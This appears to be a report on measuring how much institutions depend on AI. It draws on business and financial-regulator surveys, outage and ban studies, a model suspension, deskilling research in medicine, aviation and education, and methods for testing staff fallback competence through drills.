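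The simplest input-output models do not distinguish between these cases. In these models, an industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so losing half of any input would halve its output, whether the input is electricity or advertising. Distinguishing the cases requires a second table that records which inputs are essential. The economist Anton Pichler and co-authors used a survey that rated which inputs each industry cannot do without. Such ratings can replace eᵢⱼ in the rule above.

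Ratings for whole industries would still be too coarse for AI. A single category such as computer services might include email, data storage and a model that approves payments. Two hospitals would also get the same rating even if only one had kept a paper procedure. An authority could use industry ratings to choose where to look, but would then have to ask the institutions.

The 70% also needs a stated time. The hospital might have two weeks of credit with its suppliers, so it would not stop as soon as the payments office did. Suppose two of the five institutions could last less than a week and the other three less than a month. The share would be 20% on the first day, 40% after a week and 70% after a month. If an institution can use either of two payments offices, it fails only when both do, so the rule has to treat the pair as one essential supplier.

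Almost every institution needs electricity, telephones and a way to be paid. If AI became essential to any of these, the indirect share would approach 100% for nearly all institutions, and an authority could no longer use it to compare them. It is therefore best to report the direct share separately and to state how many links in the chain of dependence the indirect share includes.

Even when the total is high, the links between institutions show where a fallback would help most. Suppose four of the city's five indirectly dependent institutions depend only on the payments office, and the fifth depends only on the identity registry. If the payments office could run without AI, neither it nor those four would be dependent, and the total would fall from 70% to 20%. Training the hospital's own staff to work without AI would not change the total.

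### What authorities count today

Most published figures measure use of AI rather than dependence on it. ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found that about 12% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in September 2023, and about 35% in June 2026. Use was higher among firms with at least 250 employees (49%) than among those with fewer than ten (28%). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April. ABC Money reports that the share using AI was double the previous year's 16%.

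The US Census Bureau surveys businesses on whether they use AI to produce goods or services and whether they plan to within six months, and publishes the results every two weeks. The Financial Stability Board counts this survey among the most frequently updated sources available, though the survey's coverage of the largest financial institutions is uneven.

Neither question would have detected the change at the bank that switched off its rules engine, because the bank used AI both before and after. A firm can also use more AI while depending on it less, if it hires more analysts and keeps its old rules up to date.

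Financial authorities go a little further. Early in 2025 the board asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Many ask firms whether they use AI from outside suppliers, but only a few ask how material or critical the AI is. The board's list of how authorities monitor dependence on suppliers includes no specific question about how easily a firm could replace a supplier, although wider reporting on outsourcing may cover this.

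Infrequent data collection is another weakness. Fewer than half of the respondents collect data every year, and none do so more often. The Bank of England and the FCA run their survey every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models made up 17% of AI use cases. According to Lewis Silkin, generative AI made up 56% of AI systems in 2026. The two categories are not identical, but a firm's answers from 2024 would be a poor guide to what it relies on now.

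The share of responding firms that use AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but Legal 500 cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth in AI use. Most of the detailed results for 2026 come from 105 firms that completed the full survey, and they describe those firms, not the whole sector.

The Financial Stability Board proposes indicators of how critical AI suppliers are, how concentrated the market is, how easily firms could replace a supplier and how much the financial system relies on each one. It distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a vulnerability, from proxies, which give only indirect evidence. Some proxies are very indirect. For example, the largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, which is evidence of their interest in AI but not of whether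 they could process payments without it.

The 2026 British survey comes closer to measuring dependence. Lewis Silkin reports that firms rated many of their relationships with cloud companies as both highly critical and difficult to replace, and that only a minority had tested their plans for leaving. Even a tested plan may only involve moving to another supplier's AI. Three companies accounted for 54% of the reported relationships with model providers.

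Authorities could get a first estimate of dependence by asking firms which of their important services would fall below their minimum within a day of losing all AI, and which would do so within a month. These two questions would not make a questionnaire much longer. Some authorities that responded to the board recommended limiting surveys to a few valuable questions, and one credited its very high response rate to simple questions. Firms would be judging themselves, so supervisors would have to check a sample of the answers by having firms switch the AI off.

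## What outages and withdrawals of AI services reveal

A supervisor can have a firm switch off its AI to see how it copes, but unplanned failures of AI services also take AI away, and from many people at once. Economists treat such failures as natural experiments, events that researchers don't control but that change some people's circumstances much as an experiment would. If ChatGPT goes down for a reason unconnected with its users' work, and their output drops until it returns, the drop measures how much that output relied on ChatGPT, without researchers having to ask anyone how important the tool is.

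Impressions of an outage can be unreliable. After a brief Claude outage, a startup founder claimed that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. Researchers have attributed much smaller drops to outages.

To measure one, a researcher calculates

output ratio = output during the outage ÷ output expected without it.

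A ratio of 0.90 means output was 10% lower than expected. Expected output is estimated from similar hours on other days or from people who kept their access.

The comparison can mislead if the outage is connected with what users are doing. A service may crash because demand is unusually high, perhaps on a day of big financial news, when trading would have been unusual anyway. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI outages at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026. Among outages that affected software developers and had a stated cause, 19% came from too much demand and 27% from a failure at a cloud company that the AI provider relied on. A cloud failure can also stop other tools, so a researcher could wrongly attribute a fall in activity to the loss of AI. Researchers can rarely check this from providers' status reports, because 95% of them give no cause.

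### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined American share trading during eight major ChatGPT outages. The outages occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. The researchers also checked the news for other services that had failed at the same times. Trading volume fell significantly during the outages. Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures for the fall: roughly 10% in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6% in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*.

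Trading volume didn't drop until about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage, so investors were probably not using ChatGPT to place trades. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news, which fits with investors using ChatGPT to read and interpret new information. Share prices also varied less during the outages, and individual trades moved them less. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading.

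Chong compares the result with earlier research on power cuts, which found that trading fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a cut affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers. Because those cuts hit a small part of the country and a ChatGPT outage could affect its users everywhere, the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is as important to investors as electricity.

An average fall also doesn't show how many investors depended on AI. Volume would drop by 6% if every investor traded 6% less, but also if a small group responsible for 6% of trading stopped completely. Only the investors in that small group would have been unable to trade without AI. The market kept working, with at least nine-tenths of its usual volume. The outages also show little about banks' core work, since the Financial Stability Board judged in 2025 that financial firms were making only limited use of generative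 AI in critical functions.

### Programmers during Italy's ChatGPT ban

A government ban can last much longer than an outage. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the ban to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began, stopping before the Easter holiday.

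Their method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected all four countries:

effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in the other countries.

In an invented example, 30% of Italian programmers are active on a typical day before the ban and 29% after it, while the share elsewhere rises from 30% to 31%. The estimated effect is −2 percentage points, even though activity in Italy fell by only one point.

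The ban appeared to help less experienced programmers. On the first two working days after it began, they were about 10% more likely to produce something on GitHub, and the quality of their work rose. The effect then shrank. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small decline in routine work such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were unlikely to notice. If so, these beginners used the tool heavily but did not depend on it, because they could do better without it.

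Other analyses of the same ban found more harm. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that for two working days Italian users were less likely to publish a new release of their software, after which they recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) found an 8.7% drop in productivity immediately after the ban. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate. The ban's negative effects were greater among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted, which makes it more likely that the loss of ChatGPT was the cause.

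Studies of programmers may disagree partly because they count different things as output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found that successive AI tools increased saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. A study of an outage could similarly find a large fall in saved changes and a much smaller fall in releases. The smaller figure would better reflect what a software company's customers notice.

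The ban was also a weak test of losing AI. Italian programmers could still use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. They could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. *Beyond Code* notes that such workarounds can make the measured effect smaller than the true one. In 2023, these programmers were using ChatGPT to write pieces of code on request, so their experience is a poor guide for people who now give whole tasks to coding agents.

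### Outages of coding assistants in 2025 and 2026

Wu's study covers more recent tools. It looks at people who run automated trading programs, or bots, on Ethereum, a public network for cryptocurrency and other digital assets. A typical bot profits from small price differences between exchanges. Ethereum publicly records new programs and the trades that existing programs make, so Wu could observe the same operators both writing new bots and trading with bots they had already released. They might use an AI coding assistant for the writing, but the trading may not need AI.

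Wu related the number of operators releasing a new trading program each day to the hours of disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI on that day and the three days before. The calculation adjusts for the day of the week and the month. The baseline group has 8,997 accounts, and the daily data cover 650 days. For an eight-hour disruption, the estimates are:

| Day | Operators releasing a new program, relative to normal | 95% confidence interval |
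|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

In the model, each extra hour of disruption has the same proportional effect, so the ratio after eight hours is exp(8β), where β is the effect of one hour. A ratio of 0.67 gives a β of about −0.05, so each hour lowers the expected number of operators by about 5%.

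Wu explains the two dips by the stages of writing software. An outage during final testing delays a program that was due that day, while an outage during earlier work delays one due two days later. Wu's explanation is that the delayed programs are then released on day three, but this is the least certain part because the interval for that day includes 1, which means no change. Over all four days, the number of operators releasing a program is about 15% lower, with an interval from almost zero to 31%. The data therefore don't show whether the operators finished their programs late or never finished some of them.

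The case that AI outages caused the dips is stronger. Operators' releases of all lasting programs showed no clear drop, with a ratio of 0.94 and an interval that includes 1, though they should have fallen too if operators had been away from their desks. Adjusting for cloud failures on the same day barely changed the result. Wu also found that the number of programs operators released directly on Base, a faster and cheaper network connected to Ethereum, fell to 0.76 of normal during OpenAI outages.

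During AI outages, existing bots made arbitrage trades at 0.99 times their normal rate on Ethereum and 1.00 times on Base. These bots have to decide within milliseconds, while a cloud-hosted large language model takes several seconds to answer, so they could hardly consult one before each trade. An operator may therefore depend on AI to write the software but not to trade with it. Trading might also fall after some months without new programs, because operators have to keep adapting their bots as the exchanges change, but an outage of a few hours is too short to test this.

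When the value of a borrower's collateral falls too low, some bots repay part of the debt and take the collateral at a discount. During AI outages, these transactions ran at between a fifth and a half of their usual rate, depending on the comparison. Wu does not explain the drop, and the outages may not have caused it. The transactions come in bursts when prices move sharply, so there may have been fewer loans in trouble during the outages. In some comparisons, the activity was already low before the outage began.

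The study can't identify which operators use which AI service, and cryptocurrency traders are an unusual group. Its results are therefore better evidence that some programmers depend on AI for their daily releases than of how many do.

### When a fall in output amounts to dependence

In a hypothetical example, an ambulance control room and a marketing team each lose an AI system for four hours. The control room normally answers 40 calls an hour within its time limit, and the marketing team writes 40 customer emails an hour. Without AI, each manages 28 an hour, so each has an output ratio of 0.70 and ends the outage 48 items short.

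The control room's minimum service level is 38 calls an hour. Service falls below that level in the first hour of the outage, and by the end 48 callers have waited too long. Answering more calls the next day can't help them. The control room therefore depends on its AI even when an outage lasts only an hour.

The marketing team needs to write at least 1,500 emails in a 40-hour week and normally writes 1,600. In the week of the outage it writes 1,552 even if nobody works late to catch up, so the outage only delays some emails. The team writes 12 fewer emails for each hour without AI, so it could lose AI for a little over eight hours in a week before it missed its minimum.

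A study that recorded only the output ratio would treat the two services alike. Trading volume and GitHub activity have no minimum service level, so the studies measure how sensitive output is to losing AI but do not show that anything failed.

Most outages are also short enough for people to wait. The 709 disruptions in Wu's registry that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours averaged less than four hours. A programmer can spend that time in meetings or on other tasks. The study may then overstate dependence by counting postponed work as lost, and it would not show what happens once the other tasks run out.

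If users switch to another provider during an outage, the measured fall in activity is smaller. Switching probably affected the earliest studies less. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, cites an estimate that ChatGPT accounted for 77% of traffic to generative AI services, so its outages interrupted the tool that most people used. But Cheng told Lee that the large institutions that drive the market usually have several AI tools, and that the failure of one should not shut the market down. If a firm's output barely changes in an outage, its staff may be able to work without AI, or they may have switched to another chatbot. The firm's records of AI use could show which.

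AI may have improved workers' output even if that output holds steady during an outage. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. These workers kept working faster even when the assistant was down, apparently because they had learned better routines from it, so they didn't depend on it for that pace.

Researchers can keep people from waiting out an outage or switching to another chatbot by asking them to give up all AI chatbots for a longer period. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten frequent users in South Korea, including students, a software developer and an English teacher, who did this for four working days. They put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and misjudged how long work would take. Some also found that colleagues gave them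 better help than the chatbot had.

The study relied on participants' own accounts and did not measure their output. Participation was also voluntary. One student said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A voluntary study can therefore miss people exactly when they depend on AI most, whereas an outage affects them whether or not they would have volunteered.

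### Losing access without a technical fault

A provider may also withdraw a model that works well. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful models, for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the US government had issued an export control directive requiring the company to deny both models to foreign nationals. The Free Press Journal reports that the directive took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

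Anthropic said on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and customers could use Fable 5 again from 1 July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Press accounts describe the interruption as two or three weeks long. Based on the dates, it lasted about 19 days, far longer than the disruptions in Wu's estimates, which last 24 hours at most.

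Anthropic's other models remained available during those 19 days, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that sessions already under way ended in errors, while new requests went to older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Customers whose work the older models could do well enough might have lost only an unfinished task, but those who needed something the older models could not do would have lost the service until July or had to find another supplier.

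These accounts describe what happened to requests, which is not enough to show how customers' work suffered. A researcher could find out by comparing teams that had been using Fable 5 with similar teams that used other companies' models. If output fell only in the first group after 12 June and recovered after 1 July, the suspension would be the likely cause. This comparison would measure how much teams depend on having the newest model rather than an older one. The effect could be close to zero even at a firm that would stop working if it lost both.

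An order of this kind affects fallback plans differently from an outage. During an outage, engineers are trying to restore the service, and users can reasonably expect it back within hours. In June nobody could tell customers when service would return, so waiting was much riskier. A VPN had let Italian programmers reach ChatGPT, which was still running elsewhere, but it could not restore access to Fable 5 because Anthropic had withdrawn the model everywhere. Changing supplier might not have provided the same capability either, since Sobhan reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

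A future order might remove AI from only part of a workforce. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users. Such controls might let a provider or employer deny a model to some staff while keeping it running for others. A bank that tested its fallback by switching off AI for everyone would learn whether the whole team could cope, but it would also need to know whether staff who kept access could take over work from those who lost it.

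## Fallback competence: what people can still do without the system

A bank that switches off its AI for a day can learn how well its staff work without it (their fallback competence) and how much acceptable work they can finish (their fallback capacity). An institution has to measure both, because a team can do well on one and badly on the other.

### When competent staff are not enough

In this invented example, an office must settle at least 600 cases a day. If it loses its AI, 40 staff can take over. Each can handle 12 cases a day, and 90% of their decisions meet the office's standard. Then

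fallback capacity = staff × cases per person per day × share done to standard = 40 × 12 × 0.90 = 432.

Dividing by the minimum gives 432 ÷ 600 = 0.72, so the office would settle just under three-quarters of the cases it has to. The fallback fails even though each person is competent. More training in accuracy would not be enough, because perfect decisions would only raise the total to 480. The office needs 56 people who work at the present speed and accuracy, or a simpler procedure that lets the existing 40 handle 17 cases a day each.

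A large enough team can reach a high ratio even if many of its decisions are bad. Suppose the office could call on 80 people, but only 65% of their decisions met the standard. They would produce 624 acceptable decisions a day, for a ratio of 1.04, but also 336 bad ones. The office should therefore set minimums for both the number and the share of decisions that meet the standard.

### The dependency index

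A June 2026 article in the online magazine Social Europe proposes that institutions periodically test what their people can do without AI and track the gap between assisted and unassisted performance, which it calls a dependency index. The article argues that institutions mostly measure output, which AI keeps up, so a ministry can go on producing good briefings while it loses the people who could tell when a briefing is wrong. It also claims that almost no institution records the gap, but cites no survey.

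The index is flawed because the gap also widens when the AI improves and people lose no competence. The invented figures below give the share of cases that an office's staff complete to standard.

| Situation | With AI | Without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| AI improves, staff unchanged | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| AI unchanged, staff lose skill | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
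| AI gets worse, staff lose skill | 86% | 82% | 4 points |

The gap is 10 points whether the AI has improved or the staff have got worse, and it returns to 4 points when the AI and the staff have both got worse. If the office requires 85% without AI, the "Without AI" column alone shows that its staff pass in the first two situations and fail in the others.

An experiment with students shows how misleading the index can be. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students who received different kinds of help with mathematics practice. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which offered hints that teachers had helped design and avoided giving answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. The experiment ran in about fifty classrooms over four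 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

If the control group's score is set to 100 on both tests, the GPT Base group scored 148 with AI and 83 without it, a gap of 65. The GPT Tutor group scored 227 with AI and about 100 without it, a gap of about 127. These gaps are rough because the practice and the exam were different tests. Even so, GPT Tutor would appear almost twice as harmful as GPT Base on the index, although its students did about as well without AI as the control group.

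The gap between assisted and unassisted performance is still useful as an estimate of how much quality would drop if the AI disappeared today. To find out whether people are losing skill, an institution has to track their unassisted performance separately, keeping the marking scheme and the difficulty of the test cases constant from year to year. If the cases get easier, scores can rise even though people are losing skill.

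### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors still did many procedures without it.

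The researchers compared only procedures done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

With AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures. The dependency index would therefore have been 2.9 points, less than half of the fall in their detection rate without AI. The overall rate also fell, to about 24% across all procedures after the introduction, with and without AI, so a centre that watched only its overall results could have noticed the drop.

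The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, presents the result as proof of harm from a randomised comparison. But random assignment only decided which days had AI after the centres had introduced it, and the relevant comparison is between the months before and after its introduction. Other things also changed between those periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the four centres used the freed time to carry out almost twice as many procedures as before, on patients from their waiting lists. The biggest falls were at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance.

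A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it. Their rates before and after AI were not clearly different once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

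For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise. So a moderate loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, as far as the two measures are comparable. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the evidence about them is weaker.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss may fade once people work unaided all the time. Staff facing a sudden AI outage are closer to the Polish doctors, because they were using AI until it failed. If the loss does fade, staff would perform worst in the first days of an outage, and a test that began after several weeks without AI would miss that drop.

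Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not fall after their hospital introduced AI. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve through ordinary experience over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. Direct evidence is scarce in the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study.

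In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two of the pilots ever practised with the autopilot and related systems off, yet the group's scanning and control skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and spotting a failed instrument.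 When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of more than 4,600 feet. Their performance on the mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no results from before the pilots used automation, so they measured how competent the pilots were but not how much skill they had lost. Their finding about control skills is also open to dispute. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach and concluded that automation does erode fine-motor skills. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) finds that too little manual flying experience contributed to several incidents and accidents.

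If office work follows the pattern that Casner and colleagues found, staff who have used AI for years may still be able to fill in forms but no longer notice when an application contains inconsistencies. A test that checked only whether they had completed the forms would not detect this loss.

### Skills people never acquire

These doctors and pilots had all learned to do the work before they came to rely on automation. Someone who trains with AI from the start may never learn to work without it. They would then need full training from someone competent, whereas a person who has lost a skill may need only a refresher.

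The Turkish students belong in this second group, because they were learning the mathematics for the exam. The programmers in a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) and *Brainrot* describe, belong there too. The 52 participants had to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI understood the library's concepts less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code. They had not worked significantly faster. The harm was greatest among those who used the AI passively.

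*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examined up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 Chinese students. After six months of using AI, students' homework scores were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on the high school and college entrance exams fell by 24% and 18% over about two years, so a study that ended after one term would have missed much of the decline.

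The students chose whether and when to start using AI, so some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. The comparison with students who never used AI corrects for this only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The pattern of losses does support the explanation that students did worse because they skipped the practice. About 80% of the AI users finished their homework so quickly and scored so well that AI had probably done it for them, and nearly all the losses were in this group. Users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little.

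People may perform worse without AI even when they still have the skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment in which all 168 participants solved a problem themselves before some of them received AI help. After the AI was removed, those who had used it solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% in the control group, and they skipped more. They are unlikely to have lost their reading skills within one session, so they had probably become less willing to make the effort. An outage in the middle of a shift might affect staff similarly.

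*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a related result for logic puzzles, where participants who asked for AI help did worse after the researchers removed it. This is weaker evidence of harm, because people who were worse at the puzzles may have asked for help more often.

An institution can become less competent without any of its staff getting worse. Suppose 30 of the 40 staff trained before the office had AI and complete 94% of cases to standard without it, while the ten who trained later complete 78%. The average is 90%. If retirements and hiring reverse those proportions over some years and each group performs as before, the average falls to 82%, and fallback capacity drops from 432 cases a day to about 394. Social Europe argues that institutions make this worse by cutting junior jobs first, since people practise judgment in those jobs.

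The office can tell the two problems apart by keeping results for each person and each year's recruits. If the same people score lower than they did two years ago, they are losing skill. If new recruits score lower than earlier recruits did after the same time in the job, the recruits are not learning the skill.

### How to test people without AI

An institution has to test how well its staff would cope without the system, because asking them is not enough. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who practised with AI overestimated how much they had learned. How the institution tests its staff can change the result considerably.

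The drill should be unannounced. If staff know the date, they can review the old procedure beforehand and put off difficult cases. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, because pilots who expected a failure would have been looking for one. They also chose an airport most of the pilots had never flown to, so that they couldn't rely on memory, and told the copilot not to point out problems. An office can similarly use cases its staff haven't seen and make sure they don't get answers from a colleague who still has AI.

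The time of day may also affect test results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* summarises a study in which people's accuracy on new items declined over several weeks when measured immediately after they used AI, with no such decline reported for their accuracy before each session. People might therefore score higher on a test first thing in the morning than on one in the middle of a shift, when a real outage could easily happen.

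Managers should choose the staff at random, because volunteers are likely to be the people most confident of managing without AI. The South Korean study of life without chatbots has this weakness. Suppose the office tests ten people on 12 cases each, and they complete 108 of the 120 to standard. The result is 90%, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way if the cases are independent. They are not quite independent, because one weak member of staff may get many wrong, so the true margin is wider. Testing 30 people on four cases each would give a more reliable figure for the same number of cases.

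The sample also needs enough hard cases. In another invented example, staff complete 95% of easy cases to standard but only 50% of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. The average is 90.5%, high enough to obscure the poor result on hard cases. A drill with 20 cases from the usual mix would include only about two hard ones, too few to reveal the problem. The office could test equal numbers of easy and hard cases and weight the results by how common each type is. It should also publish the result for hard cases separately, because the average would fall to 77% if an outage came in a month when 40% of cases were hard.

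Testing each person on a few cases measures competence but not capacity. Measuring capacity requires the whole team to handle a normal day's volume without the system, preferably for several days, with the usual phone calls and the usual number of people on leave. This may reveal delays that individual tests would miss, such as when all 40 staff need approval from the same two supervisors.

The drill should remove every tool that a real failure would remove, not just the case system. It should test partial loss separately, because partial loss can be harder to handle than total loss. When the 747 pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when steering by hand with some automation still on, and 2 of 32 with all of it off. Office staff might likewise struggle more with a form the system has half filled in than with a blank one.

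Graders should judge all cases by the same standard, without knowing which ones staff completed with AI. How often to repeat the drill depends on how quickly each skill fades. For example, the rules that Casner and colleagues describe allow pilots to go almost two years without practice for basic flying in good visibility, but only six months for flying by instruments.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

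Many continuity plans contain a line such as "staff will process cases manually". Shelby's rule is that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". In risk management, a control is something that reduces a risk, and a written fallback doesn't do that unless the organization has the resources to carry it out.

Suppose the office calculated that it needs 56 people and listed 56 names in its plan. Since then 12 have left, and another department's plan relies on eight of the others for the same emergency. The remaining 36 could complete about 389 cases a day to standard if they were as fast and accurate as the plan assumes, which lowers the ratio from just over 1 to about 0.65. The office could find this out before running a drill by spending an afternoon checking the names against the current staff list and the other plans.

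Other gaps appear only when people try to use the fallback. The old forms may refer to a law that has changed, or new staff may have no password for the old database. Someone may have cancelled the licence for software the plan depends on.

Shelby says that if nobody could carry out the fallback, the firm should reclassify the dependency as irreducible, regardless of what its register says, and treat this as a serious finding. For a critical service, the reclassification moves the AI component from Tier 2 to Tier 1. A manager who wants to avoid that may prefer not to run the drill, so it is better for someone else to schedule it.

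### When a drill could harm clients

If AI does the job better than people, switching it off for a drill gives some clients worse service. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, in a drill covering 100 patients, doctors would miss an adenoma in about eight patients in whom they would have found one with AI.

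Working without AI during a drill may lower quality less than the trials suggest. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit, because the doctors in them may have done worse without AI after getting used to it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a randomised trial in everyday practice that found no benefit, and the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it. An institution should therefore measure how much its own AI improves performance before deciding that a drill is too dangerous. For some tasks, though, such as triaging emergency calls, even a small loss of quality would be hard to justify.

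Simulation avoids the harm, so Casner and colleagues could study failed instruments without endangering anyone. Most offices have no simulator, but they can give staff old cases whose correct outcomes they know. Old cases can also be used to test capacity. For example, half the team could spend a day on 300 old cases without AI while the other half handled the day's real cases with it. At the speed and accuracy in the example above, the 20 people without AI would complete 216 to standard, which again gives a ratio of 0.72. A half-size test can miss bottlenecks, such as the two supervisors, and people may take more or less care when they know that no client is waiting.

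In parallel running, a member of staff decides a real case without seeing the AI's answer, the AI decides it as well, and someone resolves any disagreement before the client hears the result. If the office did this for 30 of its 600 daily cases, it would need the time of two and a half people. The main drawback for clients would be some delay, but some would benefit because the comparison would also catch the AI's mistakes.

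However, people may try less hard when they know the AI will also check the case. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of breast cancer screening in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected AI support. Parallel running can therefore make staff look less competent than they would be in a real outage. It also doesn't put them under pressure to handle a high volume of cases, so it cannot replace a test of capacity.

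Live drills are the only way to test everything at once. A hospital can limit the risk by starting with a short drill on routine cases, keeping the AI ready to switch back on and agreeing in advance when to stop. Afterwards, it can recheck the results with the AI and call back any patient whose case staff got wrong, if a correction would still help. The Polish centres considered it ethical to switch AI on and off by date because colonoscopy with and without AI were both part of routine care. That argument gets weaker once doctors regard AI as standard, so a hospital should record how well its staff perform before it introduces AI.

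If a hospital decides that even an hour without AI would be unsafe, it should record the dependency as irreducible until a simulation gives it reason to think otherwise.

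## Recovery time: how long a service takes to return

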